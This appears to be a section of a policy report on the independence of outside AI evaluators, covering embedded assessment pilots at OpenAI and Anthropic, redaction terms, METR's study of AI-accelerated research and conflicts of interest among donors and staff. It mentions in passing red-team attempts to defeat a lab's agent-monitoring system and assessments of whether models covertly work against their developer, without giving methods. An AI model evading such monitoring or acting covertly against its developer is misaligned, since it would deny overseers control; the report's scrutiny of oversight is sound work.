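The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner factories paid for a trustworthy auditor to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator believed his agency knew which auditors were good. An AI lab with strong safeguards might likewise invite the toughest evaluator in order to stand out from its competitors. Anthropic may have gained some credibility by letting METR publish its criticisms. But the market for honest auditors in Gujarat was small, and most auditors still under-reported even though the regulator believed it knew who was reliable.

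Some researchers on bond ratings also argue that reputation restrains agencies. A study by a team from Penn State and other universities, published in *Management Science*, disputes the view that agencies paid by issuers cater to their clients. Sam Bonsall, one of its authors, said that the agencies are "acting responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain". His claim is hard to reconcile with the delayed downgrades that Herpfer and Maturana found. Reputation may restrain agencies in most cases but fail when a downgrade would cost a good client a lot of money.

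Auditors can have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations when there are few of them, because each has more future business to lose. The same might be true of a small group of AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues accept this reasoning but cite recent American history as evidence that even a very concentrated market does not keep reports reliable without oversight.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

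AI evaluation differs from these industries in ways that probably make bias both more tempting and harder to detect.

| Reviewers | Clients | Agreed standard | Later check on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | 473 factories in the experiment | A legal limit for each pollutant | A second reading within weeks |
| Bond rating agencies | Thousands of borrowers | A scale of grades for credit risk | Whether the borrower defaults |
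| Medical researchers | Many manufacturers | Common measures of patients' health | Other trials of the same product |
| US company auditors | Thousands of listed companies | Accounting and auditing rules | Inspections, corrected accounts, bankruptcies |
| AI evaluators | A handful of laboratories | None for how safe a model must be | Repeat tests for some claims |

An auditor in Gujarat could lose one factory as a client and keep most of its income, yet false reports were common. An evaluator that earned half of its fees from OpenAI would be under much more pressure to please its client. Rating agencies' greater leniency towards more profitable clients also suggests that this pressure grows with the client's financial importance. But journalists, competitors and other researchers study the reports on a leading AI model far more closely than anyone studied a textile factory's audit.

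Without a settled standard, outsiders can't tell leniency from honest disagreement. Gujarat's limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a measurement could show that a report was false. When METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, no instrument could settle whether they had.

The biggest difference is the lack of later measurements. Suppose a lenient auditor estimates that each of five laboratories has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, when the true chance is 1 percent. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is about 98 percent (0.999²⁵) under the auditor's estimate and about 78 percent (0.99²⁵) under the true chance. The public would therefore learn very little from a clean record about whether to trust the auditor. A rating agency that made the same mistake about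 1,000 bonds would expect one default in a year and see about ten.

These differences strengthen the case for independent payment, but the size of the effect in AI remains unknown. Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and nothing suggests that today's AI evaluators do the same. Many of the evaluators' staff could earn more at a laboratory and chose the work because they worry about AI. An experiment like Gujarat's would also be very difficult to run in AI, because there are only a handful of laboratories and even 473 factories were too few to test each reform separately.

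AI evaluators could copy the re-checks in the Gujarat reform more directly than its other parts. A second evaluator with a different funder could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model, much as Epoch AI's reserved problems were meant to check OpenAI's FrontierMath score. This would catch false scores and exaggerated claims about safeguards. It would work poorly for a claim that a model will never turn against its developer, because both evaluators could run the same test and miss the same danger. The public has to rely more on the evaluators' judgement for claims like that, so it matters more who pays them.

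## What laboratories control through access and publication terms

An evaluator that takes no money from a laboratory still needs the laboratory's consent to enter its offices, see evidence, publish findings and return for the next model. Access may give a laboratory more control than payment does, because a donor can replace a lost fee but only the laboratory can supply its unreleased model. Two arrangements made public in November 2026 are test cases. An OpenAI pilot brings four outside organisations into the company, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from a METR study of Anthropic.

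### The first embedded evaluators

Until 2026, outside evaluators could rarely see how a laboratory's staff used its models, or whether anyone was watching what its agents did.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts to do better. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including some that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

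In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits when they found gaps in the evidence. They still could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

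Both visits were short, and neither company had promised another. Dario Amodei then committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove information from a report if it was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

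Resident inspectors are common in other industries. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and that a banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors have legal powers, while an embedded evaluator has only the powers the laboratory agreed to in a contract.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

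OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments ten days after Altman's pledge. Under these principles, assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but laboratories would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

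| Assessor | Time and staff | Subject in general terms | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | A company that sells its services | Two reports |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | A company that sells its services | Findings as the work progresses |
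| METR | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring | None, under METR's policy on company money | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | One report, on released models only |

Some assessors can work more freely within these subjects than others. METR will set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will see select internal tests, a large number of transcripts and the reasoning that a handful of models write out before they answer. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to grant. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused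 and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, a normal precaution before giving outsiders access to its models. But a company could use the same power to keep out a reviewer it found too tough.

All four assessors' publications can be redacted, whether or not the assessor takes a fee. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

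A separate term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will study at least one of them. Laboratories often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so this restriction covers some of the models that most need outside scrutiny. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those it cannot publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI.

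Apollo's agreement also allows it to publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads half of the warnings from a monitoring system. Apollo could publish this if it found the same thing in the company's records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

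The rule is reasonable because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But employees sometimes tell visitors about problems they have not raised with their managers, and a company will be least willing to confirm those claims.

Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. This is better than no appeal, but OpenAI or its part-owner decides at every stage.

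OpenAI also lists conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. A cooling-off period usually stops an evaluator from joining the company or one of its competitors for a set time after the work. A disclosure period gives the company time to fix a fault before anyone publishes it. A few weeks' delay protects the public if outsiders could exploit the fault, but it does more harm if the company releases the model in the meantime, because customers will start using it before they can read the findings.

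These terms are still better for evaluators than the standard terms OpenAI published in November 2025, which made even the agreement confidential. Apollo Research and Transluce can now tell the public what conditions they work under, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The pilot falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

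NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", which is hard for them to do if the company chooses who may speak.

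OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to act. But he also thinks they should say plainly that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Six people working inside a laboratory for four months could learn far more than a team sending questions from outside, but they would not be able to read the company's messages or speak freely to most of its staff, as an employee normally could.

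Anthropic has promised a review team that would stay indefinitely, while OpenAI's pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks and its pilot with Apollo lasts four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. Anthropic's proposed limits on redaction are close to the terms Apollo accepted. Both forbid a company to remove a finding because it is embarrassing but let it remove confidential evidence. In research on how a laboratory builds its models, almost all of the evidence may be commercially sensitive, so the company could remove most of it.

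### Why laboratories set limits and evaluators accept them

Laboratories have secrets to protect. An evaluator who sits among researchers may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how engineers solve a problem that competitors are still struggling with. A leak could also help criminals, for example by revealing how to get around a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator's notes might end up in court, because after a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report. While embedded evaluation is voluntary, a laboratory can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out.

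Security is a better reason to restrict what information leaves a laboratory than to restrict what evaluators see on-site. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access because evaluators use the company's computers and the company doesn't have to send login details over the internet. Evaluators who agree to a cooling-off period before joining a competitor might also be less likely to take secrets there than ordinary employees, who may be able to move directly.

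Evaluators accept imperfect terms partly because they would otherwise see much less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo wrote that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. It then accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access", which give it less than it had said was necessary but will let it see parts of the training process that outsiders rarely see.

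The compromise is also easier to defend because evaluators can describe the conditions they work under. Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI's limits within three weeks of the announcement, and under OpenAI's older terms it might have needed permission to do so. Disclosure will not give Apollo the missing evidence, but it gives readers reason not to treat the eventual reports as a full inspection.

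A first compromise on terms risks becoming the normal arrangement. A laboratory can advertise that four respected organisations are working in its offices, and few customers will read the terms. If one evaluator refuses to come without better access, the laboratory can invite a less demanding one.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to help them. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in a dispute over information they allegedly disclosed to METR. NPR reports that the three later said they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise to host embedded evaluators.

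One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced the pilot, he called Altman's talk of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get an employee's access and are not hired "to do a specific job".

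The allegation and the researchers' complaint are about different things, so both could be true. A company must be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, or it will let in fewer outsiders. It could enforce them for legitimate reasons and still give evaluators less than it promised. The terms of the pilot support the researchers' claim that evaluators got less than promised, but they do not show whether anyone broke the rules or whether dismissal was fair.

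Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they probably make other employees more cautious. An employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator has a strong reason to say nothing, and the approved lists and attestation rules may add to that caution. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements explicitly preserve any applicable whistleblowing rights. A clear written list of what staff may discuss would also help, and would protect the company from accidental leaks.

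### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research involved much deeper access than the early visits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with three for the March visit. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

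METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

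METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

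Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed most of the key evidence. That evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks that might slow progress.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the evidence could help other developers move faster, is serious. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing one company's methods could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Without reading the missing evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much of it would have helped a competitor.

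Readers could still judge much of the evidence. METR published the index results and the reasons its estimate might be too high or too low, and it described each important redaction as far as it could. This was clearer than its earlier Frontier Risk Report, which omitted some supporting details without marking each omission. The published evidence was mixed, since the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

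A doubling of speed matters more if it is likely to continue, but that is much harder for readers to judge because Anthropic removed the material on bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, but no outside expert can now check it.

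Anthropic also controlled which questions METR could answer. The original plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, but the public did not learn whether Anthropic divides its computing power the way it claims to. The check would have helped fill the gap in what outsiders know about laboratories' own safety spending.

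The study also shows why an evaluator might accept such terms. Without METR's access, the public would have had only the more reassuring statement in Anthropic's public August risk report, that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

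In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, though he would have liked fewer. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Legislators could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors if they kept it secret. A second evaluator could do the same under a confidentiality agreement, and would be more likely than legislators to have the technical knowledge to spot a mistake.

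### Money and access compared

The Anthropic study is strong evidence that refusing payment does not guarantee an evaluator's freedom to publish. METR took no fee, and Anthropic still decided what the public could read. Goodfire, Apollo and Transluce have different sources of income, yet OpenAI can redact the work of all three. A pooled fund would not reduce laboratories' control over publication unless it could also require them to grant access and publication rights.

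However, control over access does not necessarily make an evaluator's conclusions more favourable. METR could not publish its best evidence, but it still reported that Anthropic's research had sped up dramatically, and it criticised the company's public wording. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on factories for their fees reported false measurements. No comparable experiment has tested whether fear of losing access has the same effect. The evidence suggests that control over access mainly determines how much the public can learn and check, while payment is more likely to change an evaluator's conclusions.

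The two kinds of pressure can also reinforce each other. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies because it is willing to criticise redactions. If Anthropic shut it out, METR would lose an important subject but could keep paying its staff and study other laboratories. A commercial evaluator that lost OpenAI as a client could lose both the evidence and a large part of its income. Independent funding cannot secure access, but it makes it easier for an evaluator to risk losing it.

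So far, METR has not lost access because of critical findings. Anthropic let METR return after it found weaknesses in the company's monitoring during the March visit. METR and Redwood also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and OpenAI has since agreed to further work with METR. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only two companies over a few months, when the Hugging Face attack had made it embarrassing to turn an evaluator away.

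### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

An evaluator negotiating alone has little bargaining power, so shared minimum terms could help. The AI Evaluator Forum, which also publishes the AEF-1 standard, endorsed embedded evaluation in a 2026 letter and set out conditions for making it credible. Charnock and colleagues draw four conditions on independence from the letter, and the pilot meets some of them better than others.

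| Condition | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps full editorial control | Partly. Transluce controls its report and OpenAI cannot make Apollo drop a finding for being unfavourable, but OpenAI can have evidence removed. |
| The evaluator discloses and manages conflicts of interest | Probably. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. |
| The evaluator has no significant commercial ties to the laboratory | Yes for Transluce and METR, if free computing does not count. Doubtful for Apollo and Goodfire. |
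| No payment or other reward depends on the result | Probably for payment, since OpenAI has said it never makes pay depend on results. Less clear for other rewards. |

The last condition is hard to meet because an invitation to return is also a reward. Transluce will write its first report while it and OpenAI are still settling the details of a larger assessment. Even if nobody promises better access in exchange for a more favorable report, Transluce's staff will know that a harsh one might complicate the talks. The two sides could reduce this pressure by agreeing on the terms of the second assessment before Transluce delivers its findings on the first.

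An evaluator could meet all four conditions and still see very little, so Charnock and colleagues add recommendations about access. They recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that laboratories explain any refusal. They also recommend that evaluators be present continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI's pilot provides this way to raise concerns, at least for Transluce, but not continuous presence or the access of an employee.

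If the leading evaluators all insisted on the same minimum terms, a laboratory could not easily replace a demanding evaluator with a more compliant one, but it could still choose not to invite any. Evaluators cannot prevent this themselves. The Illinois bill would, by requiring large developers to give their auditors the materials they need.

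## Donors and staff with ties to the companies under review

An evaluator that refuses a laboratory's fees may still take donations from the laboratory's employees or shareholders. The evaluator's staff may have worked at the laboratory or may hope to work there. These ties began to matter more in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies supported giving outside evaluators access and people started asking who the evaluators were.

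### Donors who own part of a laboratory

Several of the field's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn now funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested in 2022 and went bankrupt later that year. Its administrators sold the stake in 2024.

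Moskovitz has moved his stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. That should stop him from profiting personally, but the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. He made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models. It is less clear what has happened to Tallinn's stake.

Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

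Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt were all rich before they invested in Anthropic, but nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion. At that valuation, a 1 percent change in OpenAI's value would change the value of the Foundation's stake by $1.3 billion, about five times what Manifund expects the Foundation to give for AI safety in 2026. An evaluator with a large grant from the Foundation would be in much the same position as one that OpenAI paid directly.

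Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give more than any of these donors. In January 2026, all seven co-founders promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts at up to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes. They did not name recipients in the pledge. If 5 percent of that sum went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion, as much as its main funders together expect to give in 2026. Anthropic has also offered to match some employees' gifts of shares to charity, so what looks like a personal donation can include company money.

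Most of this wealth is in shares that are hard to sell until the companies list on a stock exchange. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of donations at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two listings. Much of that money would presumably go to other causes, but an evaluator that hopes for some of it has a reason to want the listings to succeed, even before it receives a donation.

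A stock market listing could also weaken the conflict of interest by making it easier for employees to sell their shares. An employee who sells every share and then donates cash no longer gains when the company passes a test, though one who donates a tenth of their shares and keeps the rest still does.

Ties to a few donors can affect a large part of the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. The laboratories ran 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly among the rest. Their funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and donors rarely publish their shareholdings.

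### Transluce's gifts from laboratory employees

Transluce, one of the four assessors working inside OpenAI, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue as gifts from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy* (last updated 3 November 2026). Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

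METR would have refused all of this money. If Transluce had done the same, its other supporters would have had to give 61 percent more to make up the difference (0.38 ÷ 0.62). Few young nonprofits could replace that much income quickly.

All the gifts were unrestricted, so Transluce could spend them on anything, and its policy rules out money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. That prevents a donor from commissioning a convenient study or blocking an awkward one, but a donor can still give nothing the following year. This matters more if few people gave. If there were 50 Anthropic donors, Transluce could survive losing one, but if a single donor supplied the whole 32 percent, losing that donor might force it to cut staff. The policy gives percentages but not the number of donors.

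These donors' motives are also unclear. An engineer who donates to an evaluator may well be worried about AI and want harsher scrutiny than their employer does, but may also own shares that would fall in value after a damning report. Transluce is now examining OpenAI, and its largest block of laboratory-linked money comes from employees of OpenAI's main competitor. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose money from a developer's competitors and their employees when it publishes findings, so the OpenAI report should include this disclosure.

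The policy counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if they worked for the company when they gave. Someone who resigned from Anthropic on Monday and donated on Tuesday would not count, even if they kept all their shares. Many employees may leave after a public listing makes them rich. Transluce's 32 percent could then fall sharply even though the money still came from the same people. Also counting donors who still hold a significant stake in the company would fix this.

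The rules on shareholdings are firmer. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers. It bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. It also treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI for these purposes, which is sensible given the Foundation's stake in the company.

Transluce's funding matters beyond its own reports because Transluce, according to its *Governance* page, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote AEF-1. The independence conditions in the forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), bar laboratories from owning or governing evaluators but don't mention gifts from laboratory employees. Transluce could therefore meet those conditions while getting more than a third of its income from people who work at two laboratories.

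### Careers and marriages

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes these donations as part of a larger pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the organisations developed with money from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger.

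Two of his examples show how closely the organisations overlap. Page Hedley, who runs the standards body Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later led the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which would sell more insurance if more companies submitted to audits.

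Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator were "Cleaner Futures". The comparison fits the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff well, since their wealth comes from the companies under review, but it fits Coefficient less well because most of Moskovitz's money came from social media. A list of connections also can't show how strong each one is. Owning a large block of a company's shares is much more likely to bias someone than having once advised the company.

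He says his concern is with the structure and whether the public can trust it, and he does not try to show that a tie changed a particular finding. He borrows a test from METR's own conflict policy, in which staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good, but METR applies it to itself, and people who have spent years in a small field may misjudge what looks normal to outsiders.

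Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some White House officials and AI executives considered safety groups too closely tied to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

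A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator's spouse was not on the board during it, which is an important point in METR's favour. But the start date doesn't rule out earlier discussions about the appointment. In future, evaluators could address this doubt by also disclosing any post that they or their spouses are discussing with the company.

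### AEF-1's conflict rules and the alleged gaps

AEF-1 is supposed to catch ties like these. Bak-Coleman wrote about the subject again in December, criticizing the standard's individual clauses, which he calls "Swiss cheese". The table lists the main rules alongside the gaps.

| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, control | The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator, organisationally or financially | Control by a competitor |
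| 2.3, policy | The evaluator must publish a conflict policy and follow it | A common line on whose gifts are acceptable |
| 2.4, disclosure | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Prompts about siblings, parents, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3), equity | The evaluator must disclose certain stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Donors' own stakes in AI companies |
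| 2.4(5), employment | The evaluator must state whether staff on the project also work for the company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire exposed the gap on competitors. The gap in the policy rule lets METR and Transluce both follow AEF-1, even though one refuses gifts from laboratory employees and the other gets 38 percent of its income from them.

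Bak-Coleman uses an invented story to illustrate the gap around family ties. A father invests in an AI company that his son and daughter start. The son gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from the father's charity. While the son is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

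The story is far-fetched, but the employment gap has already appeared in practice. An evaluator on METR's study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, because the evaluator didn't yet work for Anthropic, but it left out the job talks, which a reader would most want to know about.

METR did disclose the talks elsewhere in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, or METR's own policy, therefore led to a disclosure that the checklist did not. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same "No" without mentioning the talks elsewhere.

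This tie deserves more weight than most, because METR's team was small and readers can't check most of the key evidence it interpreted.

It is hard to guess which way an applicant would have leaned, because either answer could have suited Anthropic. METR's finding that research at the company had sped up sharply might worry a regulator but please an investor. The finding may be sound, but the rules for comparable work are stricter. American federal officials negotiating for a job with a company must withdraw from matters that affect it, and California's AB 1405 will bar auditors from even seeking work with a client during an audit.

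Bak-Coleman also found ties that had ended before the evaluation came out. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list the earlier job. A former employee may still own shares in the company or have close friends there, or may have left on bad terms and want to find fault.

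### What journals require

Scientific journals define recent ties by setting a time limit. *PNAS*, a general science journal, treats interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, asks about the previous 36 months. Either period would almost certainly have covered the move from OpenAI to METR. AEF-1 could adopt either by adding one sentence.

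The medical editors' policy is about a page long, and AEF-1 runs to 19. Some of the extra length is reasonable, because AEF-1 also has to cover access and other conditions that a journal doesn't deal with, but it could have borrowed more from medicine. Bak-Coleman complains that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI and about a third are to its authors' own work, although medicine has decades of research on conflicts of interest.

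Copying the journals' rules would not solve everything, because they mainly make authors disclose ties and don't stop companies from paying for research. Cochrane's review found that company-sponsored studies reached more favourable conclusions, even though disclosure was by then common in medicine. Journals also ask mostly about an author's own interests and who paid for the study. They rarely look into what the sponsor's donors own, so their rules offer little help with a charity whose founder holds shares in a laboratory.

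An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of getting access to the next model. This is AEF-1's hardest problem, and no journal faces it. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions, but customers and regulators might have wanted those comparisons. Disclosure lets readers know that something is missing, but it doesn't give the evaluator any more freedom to include it.

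### The UN's AI panel and Britain's taskforce

Official bodies have similar problems. Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations scientific panel that assesses AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

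The panel had already named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders. But Tech Policy Press pointed out that the panel's first report gave no amounts, and that naming donors is different from managing their influence. METR's list of donors also lacks amounts.

Part of the problem comes from how governments set up the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. That arrangement also has a drawback, since governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line.

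Britain faced the same complaint. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) examined the backgrounds of people on the government taskforce that later became UK AISI, and warned that private interests might unduly influence it. Taxpayers funded the taskforce, but it needed people who understood the most advanced models, and many of them had links to AI companies or to the charities that fund AI safety. Governments can replace a donor who has a stake in an AI lab more easily than they can find experts with no history in the field.

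### How evaluators and laboratories reply

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. The second point is strong. In METR's March test of Anthropic's monitoring, some weaknesses were hard to see without detailed knowledge of the company's systems, and someone who had worked on similar systems would have known where to look. A ban on former employees would exclude many of the people most likely to find flaws in their old employer's systems.

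The field's small size explains the conflicts but doesn't make them harmless. As with Goodfire, people with ties to a company could look for weaknesses and leave the verdict to colleagues who have no such ties.

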